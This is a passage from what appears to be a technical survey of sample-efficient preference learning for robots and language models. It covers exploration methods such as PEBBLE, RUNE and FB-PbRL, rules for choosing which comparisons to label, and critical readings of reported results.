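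One weakness of the bound is the factor $\kappa^2$, which grows exponentially with the total reward a trajectory can earn and reached nearly 500 million in the bound of Wang and colleagues. Zhan and colleagues propose having people compare two actions in the same situation instead of two whole trajectories. With this change, $\kappa^2$ grows exponentially only with the reward that one wrong action can lose. If that loss is never more than 2, $\kappa^2$ is about 90 however long the episode is. But the judge has to decide which action would turn out better if every later action were the best possible, which may be hard to foresee.

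The other weakness is that somebody has to supply the features. Without them, the algorithm could treat each combination of state and action as a separate feature, but $d$ would then be 400 instead of 10 in the example above, and the bound on the number of labels would be 1,600 times higher.

### Novelty first, labels second

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, built a practical system that also explores before asking for labels. It works on simulated robots without hand-chosen reward features or a learned model of the environment:

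1. The policy explores for 10,000 steps, and its only reward is a bonus for novelty.
2. An annotator compares pairs of clips from the recorded experience, and a reward model learns from the answers.
3. The reward model scores every step the robot has ever taken, and the new scores replace the old ones in memory.
4. The policy trains on this memory and gathers more experience, which goes into the memory too.

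Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the labels run out, after which the policy keeps training on the final reward model.

The novelty bonus for reaching state $s_t$ is

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest of the states in memory. A posture at a distance of 0.5 from this neighbour earns −0.69, and one at a distance of 4 earns 1.39. Once the robot has adopted the second posture many times, its neighbours are close and the bonus falls. Training on the bonus therefore spreads the robot's visits more evenly over the states it can reach.

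Step 3 makes old experience reusable by rescoring the whole memory with the current reward model, which takes some extra computing but no extra labels. The 2017 system trained its policy only on fresh experience, because the reward model kept changing and old scores went out of date. For example, suppose an early reward model gave a step forward 0.2, and the current one gives the same step 0.9. Without rescoring, the policy would still learn from the outdated 0.2.

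Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three walking and running tasks, with a simulated annotator and ten runs per condition. They gave it a budget of 400, 700 or 1,400 labels, and with 1,400 it matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. The baseline, a new version of the 2017 method, had 1,400 or 2,100 labels and fell short of its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched true-reward training on six robot-arm tasks.

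The two systems used different learning algorithms, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much exploration contributed. An ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes, gives a better idea, though it covers only one task, four-legged walking with 1,400 labels. On that task, rescoring improved performance significantly, and adding the exploration phase improved both the speed of learning and the final result. The same exploration phase also helped the baseline on two of the three walking and running tasks.

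Lee and colleagues then acted as judges themselves, watching one-second clips for at most an hour per behaviour:

| Behaviour | Human comparisons |
|---|---|
| Cart swinging a pole | 50 |
| One-legged robot doing a backflip | 50 |
| Four-legged robot waving a front leg | 200 |
| Two-legged robot walking on both legs | 200 |

The 2017 backflip took 900 comparisons, 18 times as many as the other backflip. Nobody measured the quality of the two backflips on a common scale, and in both cases the judges were researchers who knew their system well. The last behaviour in the table corrected a fault in a hand-written reward, which gave the robot the maximum score even when it walked on one leg.

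### Exploring where the reward models disagree

PEBBLE's novelty bonus does not depend on the goal. This is unavoidable before the first label arrives, but after that the labels can guide exploration too. RUNE (2022) trains several reward models on the same comparisons and adds a bonus where their predictions differ.

For example, suppose three reward models score one action 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and another 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65. The second action has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.5, but the standard deviations are about 0.24 and 0.04. If the bonus equals the standard deviation, the first action scores 0.74 and the second 0.64. The policy then tries the first action more often, and a judge who sees clips of it can settle the disagreement. If all the models have learned that the colour of the floor doesn't matter, the policy gets no bonus for visiting floors of different colours. The method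 fails when the models agree on a wrong answer, because the policy then gets no bonus for behaviour that would expose the mistake.

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, apply the same idea to planning. Their system learns a model of the environment as well as a reward, and starts with no recorded data. At each step, it imagines many short sequences of actions and scores each one by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big(\bar r_t + \lambda_r u^r_t + \lambda_d u^d_t\big) + \gamma^H \big(\bar q_H + \lambda_q u^q_H\big)$$

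Here $\bar r_t$ is the average predicted reward at step $t$ of the imagined sequence, and $\bar q_H$ is the average estimate of the total reward the robot will collect after the sequence ends. The terms $u^r$, $u^d$ and $u^q$ measure uncertainty about the reward, the environment and that later total. The weights $\lambda$ set the size of each bonus, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The robot performs the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. When the label budget runs out, it stops planning and follows an ordinary learned policy.

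Nabail and colleagues compared the systems on ten robot-arm tasks with a simulated annotator. The table shows success rates averaged over all of training, so a system that learns sooner scores higher than one that learns later, even if both end up equally good.

| System | Average success |
|---|---|
| UBP2 | 76.1% |
| UBP2 without the reward bonus | 75.5% |
| UBP2 without the value bonus | 74.3% |
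| UBP2 without the environment bonus | 69.8% |
| UBP2 without its rule for choosing comparisons | 69.3% |
| UBP2 with none of these | 62.6% |
| RUNE | 60.8% |

The version with none of the additions did only slightly better than RUNE, so learning a model of the environment seems to help little unless the system also uses its uncertainty to guide exploration. Removing the reward bonus, the one closest to RUNE's, barely changed the average score, while removing the environment bonus lowered it by more than six points. For these tasks, finding out how objects respond to the arm may matter more than exploring uncertain rewards. The evidence for ranking the bonuses is weak, though, because the ablations used five runs per task and results on the harder tasks varied a lot between runs.

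### Learning the features before the labels

The bound of Zhan and colleagues depends on the number of features, and the designer has to choose them. Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, learn the features from unlabelled recordings instead. Their method, FB-PbRL, builds on an earlier technique, forward-backward representations, and needs no experience beyond the recordings.

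The technique starts from a count of future visits. Suppose a cleaning robot at the front door turns left and then follows its policy, spending 3 steps in the kitchen, 5 in the hall and 2 on the stairs, with later steps counting for less. If the reward is 1 per step in the kitchen and −1 per step on the stairs, turning left is worth $3 - 2 = 1$. If the reward changes to 1 per step in the hall, the same counts give a value of 5. The visit counts are therefore enough to calculate an action's value under any reward.

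The difficulty is that a new reward calls for a new policy, which has different visit counts. Forward-backward representations deal with this by describing each task with a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers and learning a policy for every $z$. Two neural networks predict the visits. The forward network $F(s,a,z)$ takes the current state, the action and the task. The backward network $B(s',a')$ takes a possible future state and action. The product

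$$F(s,a,z)^\top B(s',a')$$

estimates how often the policy for task $z$ will later reach that future situation, relative to how common it is in the recordings.

Training needs no reward because the predictions only have to be consistent over time. The visits predicted from the current state must equal the visit on the next step plus the discounted visits predicted from the next state. The system draws random task vectors, measures the mismatch on recorded steps and adjusts both networks to reduce it.

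When a reward $r$ becomes available, the task vector $z$ is the average of $B(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over the recordings. The value of an action is $F(s,a,z)^\top z$, and the policy picks the action with the highest value. This gives a policy for the new reward with no further training, but it requires numerical rewards, which human comparisons don't provide.

Yang and colleagues replace the numerical rewards with a search. They assume that the reward is linear in the backward features:

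$$r(s,a) = B(s,a)^\top \psi$$

Training also keeps the features roughly uncorrelated and on the same scale, and in that case the weight vector $\psi$ equals the task vector $z$. The judges' answers therefore give information about $z$ directly. If $b^+$ and $b^-$ are the average backward features of the preferred clip and the rejected one, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P = \frac{\exp(z^\top b^+)}{\exp(z^\top b^+) + \exp(z^\top b^-)}$$

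Suppose there are two features, and their averages are (0.8, 0.1) in the preferred clip and (0.2, 0.5) in the rejected one. The task vector (1, 0) gives this answer a probability of 65%, and (0, 1) gives it 40%, so the answer is evidence for (1, 0) over (0, 1). The search looks for the vector that makes all the answers together most likely.

As long as the features stay fixed, this search is a convex problem, so a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. It has only a few hundred unknowns, while a neural reward model has many more and no such guarantee. The published algorithm also rescales $z$ to a fixed length after each update. The set of vectors of a given length isn't convex, so the guarantee strictly holds only without this step.

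The task vector found this way may still be far from anything the networks were trained on. A second stage therefore adjusts the networks and the vector together, using both the comparisons and the recordings. The guarantee no longer holds after this stage, but the results improve greatly.

### What FB-PbRL achieved

The main tests used 16 simulated tasks in four environments, each with 5 million recorded steps from a program that sought novelty. A simulated annotator supplied 2,000 comparisons per task. The table shows average scores, out of a maximum of about 1,000.

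| Environment | Best earlier preference method | Search only | Search and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot (Cheetah) | 313 | 424 | 622 |
| Two-legged robot | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Four-legged robot | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| Moving a point through a four-room maze | 338 | 69 | 571 |

The paper reports a search-only average of 344.7 on Cheetah, but the four task scores average 424. The search alone beat the earlier methods with the three robots but did much worse in the maze, so fine-tuning is essential to the method.

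In a separate test with shorter clips, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the average score for the four-legged robot by only about 10%. At four seconds per answer, 200 comparisons take about 13 minutes. All four tasks in an environment used the same round of pretraining, which took about 20 hours of computing.

There is much less evidence from human labels. Yang and colleagues used existing human comparisons, 200 for a button-pressing task and 100 for each of two versions of a task in which a robot hand turns a pen. FB-PbRL scored 71.2 on the button task, against 70.0 for the better of two earlier methods. On the pen task, it scored lower in one version (70.2 against 76.3) and higher in the other (89.0 against 75.1).

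The pen results are weak evidence about learning from people, because the human labels contradicted the true reward 60% of the time in one version and 55% in the other, more often than random labels would have. A policy that scores well with such labels probably gained its skill from the recordings, some of which came from human demonstrations. For this task, the researchers had also added a behaviour-cloning component to the networks.

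The method depends on the reward being linear in the learned features. To test this, Yang and colleagues took 10,000 recorded steps and fitted the true reward as a weighted sum of the features. The average squared error was low in all four environments and almost zero in the maze. But the reward in the maze is nearly always zero, so the low error there doesn't show that the features can represent its goals. If only one recorded step in 1,000 earned a reward of 1, predicting zero everywhere would give an average squared error of 0.001 while missing the goal completely. Measuring the error only on the steps where the reward is high would be a more reliable check.

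Yang and colleagues also bound how far the policy from the search alone can fall short. Part of the bound shrinks with more labels, provided the labelled pairs differ in every feature direction. Another part is the error left over from pretraining, which more labels can't reduce.

### When unlabelled exploration fails

A novelty bonus rewards every kind of difference equally. The simulated four-legged robot has a state of 78 numbers. Even if each number could only be high or low, there would be $2^{78}$ (about $3 \times 10^{23}$) combinations, and the robot could never visit more than a tiny fraction of them. Most of these postures are useless, such as the many ways of lying on its back with its legs at odd angles. The robot can collect novelty bonuses from them for a long time without taking a step. The judges then see varied behavior that is unrelated to the task.

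A short walking task with a good novelty measure may avoid this problem. In a large environment, the more serious difficulty is reaching rare states at all. If a door opens only after 20 correct moves in a row, with four choices for each move, a random policy succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. A demonstration can solve this by showing a route to the rare states, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge.

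The maze in the FB-PbRL tests shows the same problem on a small scale. The recordings start in the top-left room and seldom reach the bottom-right one. After fine-tuning, the policy scored 927 at reaching the centre of the top-left room but only 6 at reaching the centre of the bottom-right room. Five methods that received true rewards instead of comparisons also did badly in the bottom-right room, where the best scored 236. More labels would hardly have helped, because the recordings contained too little experience of that room. Before paying judges, a team can check for such gaps by counting how often its recordings include the places or situations the task is likely to involve.

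Exploration can also be dangerous outside a simulator. A broken vase is a new state, so a robot trained only to seek novelty would earn a bonus for breaking it. The environment bonus in UBP2 raises the same concern because it sends the robot where its predictions are least reliable. Nabail and colleagues note that real interaction can be costly or risky, which is one reason to learn from few steps, but they tested only in simulation. A team working with real machines could explore in a simulator first, restrict the robot's speed and force, or learn from recordings of normal operation, though each option leaves some behaviour out of the recorded data.

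### The counterpart in language models

Language models get most of these benefits from pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word in a very large collection of text that no one has labelled for quality. A pretrained model can produce many kinds of response, which gives judges varied behaviour to compare. Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, so it can reuse the internal features formed during pretraining. A few thousand comparisons can then adjust a model with billions of parameters because it has already learned most of what it knows from the text.

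The analogy with exploration is loose. People wrote the text for their own purposes, so it resembles a huge set of unsorted demonstrations more than a robot's random practice. It also doesn't show what happens when the model acts. A language model operating a company's software may have read the manual and still not know what a particular button does in that company's system. For such tasks, the developer again needs a safe place where the model can try things before anyone judges the results.

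## Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Ten thousand clips make about 50 million possible pairs, and a team may be able to pay for labels on only 1,000 of them. Many pairs aren't worth labeling, because the two clips barely differ or because the reward model already predicts the answer correctly. Query selection is meant to avoid those pairs.

### Five selection rules

Most rules need a measure of what the learner doesn't yet know. The learner usually gets one by keeping several candidate reward functions that all fit the answers so far. The candidates can be an ensemble (reward models trained from different random starting points) or samples from a probability distribution over reward weights like the one in DemPref. Suppose there are $M$ equally likely candidates, and candidate $m$ predicts that a person will prefer the first item of a pair with probability $p_m$. The average prediction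 is $\bar p$.

The simplest rule is to choose at random, giving each of the $N$ available pairs probability $1/N$. This needs no predictions, and a team can send out all its questions at once.

Another rule picks the pair with the most uncertain predicted answer, which is the pair with the highest value of

$$\bar p\,(1-\bar p)$$

This is largest when the average prediction is 50%.

Disagreement sampling picks the pair on which the candidates' predictions vary most:

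$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(p_m-\bar p)^2$$

Expected information gain measures how many bits the answer should reveal about which candidate is right:

$$H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty formula for a yes/no answer, used earlier to measure the information in a label. The first term is the learner's total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the true reward, because people's answers are partly random.

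The last rule picks the pair whose answer should improve the policy most. If $V_r(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average under reward $r$, and $q$ is the person's answer, the expected improvement is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[V_r(\pi)\mid q\big]\Big]-\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[V_r(\pi)\big]$$

This compares the best policy the learner could choose after hearing the answer with the best it could choose now.

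The table applies the three middle rules to six pairs, with four equally likely candidates.

| Four predictions for the first item | Predicted uncertainty | Disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 bit |
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 90%, 90%, 10%, 10% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.53 bits |
| 30%, 30%, 70%, 70% | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.12 bits |
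| 65%, 65%, 100%, 100% | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.20 bits |

All four candidates make the same prediction for the first pair, so the answer gives the learner no information. For the second pair, two candidates predict one answer and two predict the other, so the answer eliminates half of them, which is one bit of information. For the third pair, every candidate gives each answer a probability of one half. Predicted uncertainty is therefore as high as possible, but the answer again gives the learner no information. A learner that chooses pairs only by predicted uncertainty could use all its comparisons on pairs like the third.

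Disagreement sampling avoids this mistake, but it still ranks some pairs differently from information gain. It ranks the fifth pair above the sixth, although the sixth is more informative. If the person picks the second item of the sixth pair, that answer rules out the two candidates that gave the first item a probability of 1, whereas no answer to the fifth pair can rule out any candidate.

### Information that doesn't change behaviour

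Two pairs can be equally informative but differ greatly in value. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route that passes close to people or a wide route around them. The short route is worth 10 under candidates 1 and 2, where people don't mind the robot passing close, and 0 under candidates 3 and 4, where they do. The wide route is worth 6 under all four. The short route averages 5, so the robot would currently take the wide one.

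A question about passing close separates candidates 1 and 2 from 3 and 4. Half the time the robot learns that it can take the short route and earn 10, and otherwise it earns 6, so the average rises from 6 to 8. A second question, about ramps and stairs, might separate candidates 1 and 3 from 2 and 4. It would also supply one bit, but if the building has neither ramps nor stairs, the answer wouldn't raise the average.

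Calculating the expected improvement can mean training a policy for every possible answer to every candidate pair. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, avoid this by having the designer supply a function $f(r, r')$ that measures how similarly two rewards behave. Their rule picks the pair that maximises

$$\sum_q \frac{\mathbb{E}_{r,r'}\big[P(q\mid r)\,P(q\mid r')\,f(r,r')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[P(q\mid r)\big]}$$

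The result is the average similarity of two rewards drawn at random from those still plausible after the answer. In the robot example, let $f$ be 1 if two rewards have the same best route and 0 otherwise. The question about passing close scores 1, because either answer determines the best route. The question about ramps scores 0.5, the same as asking no question.

The similarity function can also test whether two rewards rank a set of runs in the same order. If those runs come from the place where the robot will work, people can label clips from a simulator while the rule chooses comparisons based on what matters in that place. Ellis and colleagues tested this approach on a synthetic problem, a simulated assistive robot and a language task. It outperformed choosing comparisons by information gain by up to 85% when the learned reward had to transfer to a new setting.

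They also describe an earlier rule by Wilde and colleagues. It selects two plausible rewards for which mistaking one for the other would lead to poor behavior, then shows the person the best run under each. For the delivery robot, that means showing the short route beside the wide one. The rule requires a quick way to find the best run for any reward, which is often unavailable.

### Early tests with robots and games

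Disagreement sampling had mixed results in 2017, and in 2018 Ibarz and colleagues found that it had no advantage over random choice on Atari games. In the 2021 PEBBLE experiments, selecting uncertain pairs helped on the harder four-legged walking task but gave no extra benefit on two simpler tasks.

These results are weak partly because an ensemble's disagreement is a poor measure of uncertainty. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, call it a crude approximation of the best possible information gain. A few networks trained on the same answers can make the same mistake. They can also disagree about a pair by chance, and a search through thousands of pairs for the largest disagreement will tend to find such pairs.

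The reward models also often disagree most about strange behaviour they have rarely seen, such as a robot lying upside down with its legs tangled. Labels for such clips may do little to help the models score a competent policy's runs. People may also find the clips hard to judge, and the models are then trained on their mistakes. On an easy task, random pairs may already cover everything the policy needs.

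Cercola and colleagues replace the ensemble with a single reward model and a calculation of how precisely the answers determine the weights in its last layer. That layer has only about 512 weights in their language-model tests, so the calculation takes little compute. Their rule first picks a strong candidate, then chooses its rival by mixing a score for how good the rival seems with a score for how uncertain the comparison is. In 38 simulated runs on a two-dimensional optimisation problem, an equal mixture reached the best solution with the fewest questions. Choosing the rival by uncertainty alone was less efficient.

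### What theory says about random prompts

When collecting comparisons to train a language model, a team chooses the prompts as well as the responses. Teams commonly draw prompts at random from a large collection. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) constructs a case in which random sampling fails.

Suppose there are $N$ prompts with two possible responses each, and the reward depends on two features. On all but one prompt, the responses differ only in the first feature. On the remaining prompt, the better response is worse on the first feature but much better on the second. If a team labels far fewer than $N$ prompts chosen at random, it will probably miss that prompt. The fitted reward then gives no weight to the second feature and ranks the wrong response higher on the missed prompt.

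With 10,000 prompts and 100 labels, this happens at least 98% of the time. The score difference on the odd prompt is about 9, so judges would almost never choose the response the policy gives. Das and colleagues measure a policy by its worst prompt, but averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is only about 0.0009. The theorem is therefore a good argument against random sampling when one rare kind of prompt, such as a question about a medical emergency, matters a great deal, but it isn't evidence that random sampling gives poor results on average.

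Their algorithm chooses the prompt and the two responses together. For each possible comparison, let $z$ be the difference between the two responses' features. The algorithm picks the comparison with the largest value of

$$\sqrt{z^\top A^{-1} z}, \qquad A=\lambda I+\sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,z_s z_s^\top$$

The sum runs over the earlier comparisons, $p_s$ is the current prediction for each, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. This resembles the rule that Zhan and colleagues use to choose pairs before any labels arrive, except that comparisons with nearly certain answers count for less. In the example, after one label on an ordinary prompt, the odd prompt has the highest score, so the algorithm asks about it next. The worst-case loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ as the number of labels $T$ grows. In experiments with two small language models, GPT-2 and Gemma 2B, a simplified version of the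 algorithm did better than choosing prompts at random.

The square of this score, $v = z^\top A^{-1}z$, is roughly the variance of the predicted score difference, and the earlier rules differ in how they use it. When the candidates differ only slightly, disagreement is about $[p(1-p)]^2\,v$, and information gain is proportional to $p(1-p)\,v$. The most-uncertain-prediction rule doesn't use $v$, so it can't distinguish a pair that the data show to be evenly matched from one the learner has no data about.

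Ji, He and Gu, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024), let the prompts arrive in any order and decide only whether each comparison deserves a label. Their algorithm requests one when its uncertainty about the answer exceeds a threshold. Let $d$ be the number of features and $\Delta$ the smallest gap between the best response and a worse one on any prompt. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the total regret and the number of labels are at most about

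$$\frac{d^2}{\Delta} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With 10 features and a gap of 0.5, the formulas give a regret of 200 and a label count of 400. With a gap of 0.1, the regret is 1,000 and the label count is 10,000. Apart from the logarithms, neither figure grows with the number of prompts the system handles.

The bound is weak because $\Delta$ is the smallest gap across all prompts. Many prompts have two nearly equal responses, and one such prompt can make the bound enormous, even though choosing the worse response there does almost no harm. Ji and colleagues report that, in practice, a DPO version of their method matched ordinary DPO with about half the labels.

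### Choosing a whole batch

A rule that scores pairs one at a time can fill a batch with near-copies of the same question. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use experimental design, a branch of statistics, to choose the batch as a whole. If $x$ is the difference in features between two runs and $V$ summarises the comparisons already made, they look for the batch that maximises

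$$\log\det\Big(V+\sum_x n_x\,xx^\top\Big)$$

where $n_x$ is the number of times people judge pair $x$. The determinant is large only if the batch gives information in every feature direction.

Suppose the delivery robot has recorded 100 pairs. The runs differ by one unit of speed in 99 pairs and by one unit of closeness to people in the other. If $V$ starts as the identity matrix, labelling every pair once gives a determinant of $100\times 2=200$. Asking about speed 13 times and closeness 14 times gives $14\times 15=210$. The second plan provides more information by this measure with 27 labels instead of 100, but it requires 14 different people to judge the same pair of clips.

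The algorithm builds such a batch by repeatedly adding the pair that raises the determinant most, and stops once the batch is as informative as labelling every recorded pair. Between batches, the robot keeps recording until the new pairs would raise the determinant by a set factor. The number of batches therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of recorded pairs, and many people can label the pairs in each batch at the same time.

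In the worst case, choosing comparisons carefully doesn't reduce how fast the number of labels grows. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a proof that keeping regret down to about $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds can take a number of labels proportional to $T$. Ji and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming a clear gap between good and bad responses. When Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested their design on a simulated pole-balancing task, it performed best and used far fewer labels than asking about every pair. However, the labels came from the task's true reward rather than from people, and pole balancing is one of the easiest tasks in the field.

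### A first test on language models

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested four ways of choosing which responses to compare. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 responses, and an ensemble of ten small networks scored them. A larger reward model, trained on human comparisons, acted as the annotator. Its answers were realistically noisy; given the same pair twice, it chose the same response only about 62% of the time.

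Disagreement sampling, or infomax, did very well at first but later fell far behind a rule called double Thompson sampling. That rule picks one network from the ensemble at random and takes the response it scores highest. It then keeps picking networks at random until one scores a different response highest, and a person compares the two. Both responses therefore have some chance of being the best, whereas infomax may use labels to measure exactly how bad a poor response is. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the quality that random pairs gave after 30,000.

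The experiment didn't train the language model. It measured quality by having Gemini Nano write 100 responses and keeping the one with the highest learned reward. The responses available for comparison also came from the same fixed model.

### The Google DeepMind study of 2026

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, added query selection to a system that trains the policy as well. It starts from a version of Gemma, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning. Training then repeats four steps:

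1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. One hundred reward heads predict which response the annotator would choose in each pair. For each prompt, the algorithm selects the pair whose predicted probability varies most across the heads.
3. The annotator chooses between the two responses, and the reward model and its heads train on the 64 answers.
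4. The policy trains briefly on the updated reward model's scores, and the next batch begins.

A head is a small network that turns the internal features of a shared language model into a score. Each of the 100 heads adds its own correction to a common estimate of the reward. Part of each correction is random and fixed, and training adjusts the rest. The fixed parts keep the heads different where there are few answers to make them agree. The extra networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

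One prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, so a label for it would be almost worthless. The pair with the most variance is "positive" and "Neutral.", and the person's choice between them settles which reading of the comment is right.

Step 4 includes a small change that turned out to be essential. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The usual update raises or lowers the probability of a response in proportion to $p-\tfrac12$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that it beats the other response. Asghari and colleagues use

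$$p-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

with a small positive $\epsilon$. If $p$ is 0.7 for one response and 0.3 for the other, the ordinary signals are +0.2 and −0.2. With $\epsilon=0.01$, they become +0.21 and −0.19. A plausible reason why this helps is that pushing down a response doesn't determine what replaces it, so probability can drift to text that is worse than either. The positive term counteracts that by slightly favouring what the model already writes. Stopping before the collapse or training more slowly also avoided it, but both gave worse results.

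With fewer than 20,000 labels, the system matched a conventional one trained on 200,000. This tenfold reduction comes from two changes, one of which is the switch from offline to online training. The conventional, offline system collects all its labels on responses from the starting model before training the policy. The new, online system updates the policy after every 64 labels, so people always judge its current behaviour. Kim and colleagues' theory of coverage predicts a large benefit from this switch alone.

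Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version that picks two of the 16 responses at random. It did much better than the offline system, and adding query selection improved it further. Query selection should be judged by its improvement over this random version, but they report the tenfold saving only for online training and query selection together. Part of the online system's gain also comes from unlabelled responses, because for every labelled pair the policy trains on several others that only the reward model has scored.

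A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback supplied every label in the experiment, instead of people. The same model then judged how often the trained policy beat the starting one, so if it favors long answers, for example, the policy would get credit for learning to write them. It also generates its labels with the Bradley–Terry formula, exactly as the learning algorithm assumes, and confusing questions don't make its labels less reliable. But it is much larger than the policy, so its preferences are at least too complicated for the policy to represent easily.

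The abstract also claims a 1,000-fold saving, with one million labels doing the work of a billion. This is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve of the form

$$w(n)=1-0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to each system's win rate $w$ after $n$ labels, and extended both curves far beyond the data. The offline curve has to stretch from 200,000 labels to a billion. Going from a tenfold to a 1,000-fold saving requires the exponent $b$ to be about 2.2 times as large for the new system as for the old. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

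Oddly, selection by variance worked very well here after falling behind in 2024. It may have done better because the policy now improves during training. Most of the policy's 16 responses are then reasonably good, so a label for any two is likely to help find the best.

### Clear contrasts and close contests

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) question whether the most informative pairs are the best to train on. They build on the hypothesis that a model learns most from a large difference in quality between two responses, even if neither is very good. For each prompt, 30 open models each write a response, a selection rule picks two of the responses, and an AI judge compares them.

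One new rule, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the largest plausible difference in score. Suppose the plausible scores range from 1.5 to 2.5 for response A, −1.5 to −0.5 for B, −0.5 to 3.5 for C, and −1 to 3 for D. Infomax picks C and D, because the learner has almost no idea which is better. DeltaUCB picks C and B, because C could be as much as 5 points better. Another new rule, double reverse Thompson sampling, pairs the response that scores highest under one randomly drawn reward function with the response that scores lowest under another.

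Melikidze and colleagues compared nine rules by training both reward models and language models on the resulting data. The two new rules gave the best results overall, and matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. This is consistent with the theory of information gain. A pair with a large, predictable difference teaches the learner little about the reward, but it gives DPO a reliable example of what to do more and less of. The right rule therefore depends on whether the labels will train a reward model or the policy directly.

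Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, recommend nearly the opposite. Their Swiss InfoGain method borrows from chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar scores. After each round, it pairs items to maximize $p(1-p)$, which they call information gain but which is the predicted-uncertainty rule. In simulations with 100 items, each with a hidden quality score, the method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairing with the Bradley–Terry model recovered the scores more accurately but needed more than 17,500 comparisons.

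Comparing items with similar estimated scores is useful in the simulation because the only goal is to order a fixed list, and those items may be in the wrong order. A reward model has to score responses it has never seen, which the simulation didn't test.

### Telling people what to look at

All these rules choose the question but don't help the person answer it. The method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) also tells the person why the robot is asking. Suppose someone demonstrating how to carry a cup of coffee keeps it well away from a laptop but ignores how close it passes to people. The demonstrations then give misleading evidence about closeness to people.

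An earlier method by the same group detects which features the demonstrator neglected, and a language model identifies irrelevant ones. The new system keeps what the demonstrations showed about the laptop, discards what they seemed to show about people, and assumes that irrelevant objects have a weight near zero. It then chooses comparisons by information gain. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about closeness to people, so the two paths in a question usually differ in how close they come to people. A short explanation tells the person answering to concentrate on that difference.

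In simulation, correcting the starting beliefs in this way gave results 13% better than ordinary selection by information gain after five questions, and 11% better after ten. In a user study, 12 people answered ten questions for each of two tasks under four conditions. The corrected beliefs and the explanations each improved the learned reward significantly, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload.

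The study gave the system the correct list of neglected features, so it doesn't show what happens when the system misidentifies them. In simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations improved the results for a few questions and then made them worse. Someone who attends only to closeness gives no information about how to balance it against keeping the cup upright. One participant similarly complained that it was unclear how much priority the feature should have. A team could use explanations for the first few questions and then ask people to judge the whole behaviour.

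### The practical costs of choosing

Selected questions may be harder to answer than random ones. Information gain should rule out a pair if every candidate predicts even odds, but the formula doesn't account for clips that are confusing to watch. Suppose people answer "can't tell" to 30% of selected pairs and 5% of random ones. Each answered selected pair must then provide at least 36% more information than an answered random one to justify the selection. Recording the share of unanswered questions is easy and reveals the problem early.

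Frequent updates also add waiting time. At 64 labels per update, collecting 20,000 labels takes 313 rounds. If annotators take an hour per round and work eight hours a day, the labeling takes 39 working days, and the computers sit idle for much of that time. The vendor contract that Lambert describes, with six weekly deliveries, would allow six rounds of about 3,300 labels. A team with such a contract would benefit more from a method that designs large batches than from one that needs constant updates.

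The labels may also be less useful for training other models. A selection rule picks the pairs that one reward model is unsure about, often from the responses of one policy. If the team later switches to a different base model, the new model may be unsure about different pairs. Melikidze and colleagues found that their data worked with several training algorithms, but their main comparison of selection rules used only one base model. Random pairs are less efficient for the first model, but they don't depend on what it is unsure about.

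Selected pairs are also unsuitable for measuring the reward model's accuracy, because they were selected for being unusual. A team therefore needs a separate set of randomly chosen pairs that it never trains on. It can also use this set to test the selection rule, by training one reward model on selected pairs and another on the same number of random pairs, then comparing their accuracy on it. With 200 test pairs, a measured accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a test of this size will detect only a large benefit.

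## Fitting a reward model to few labels

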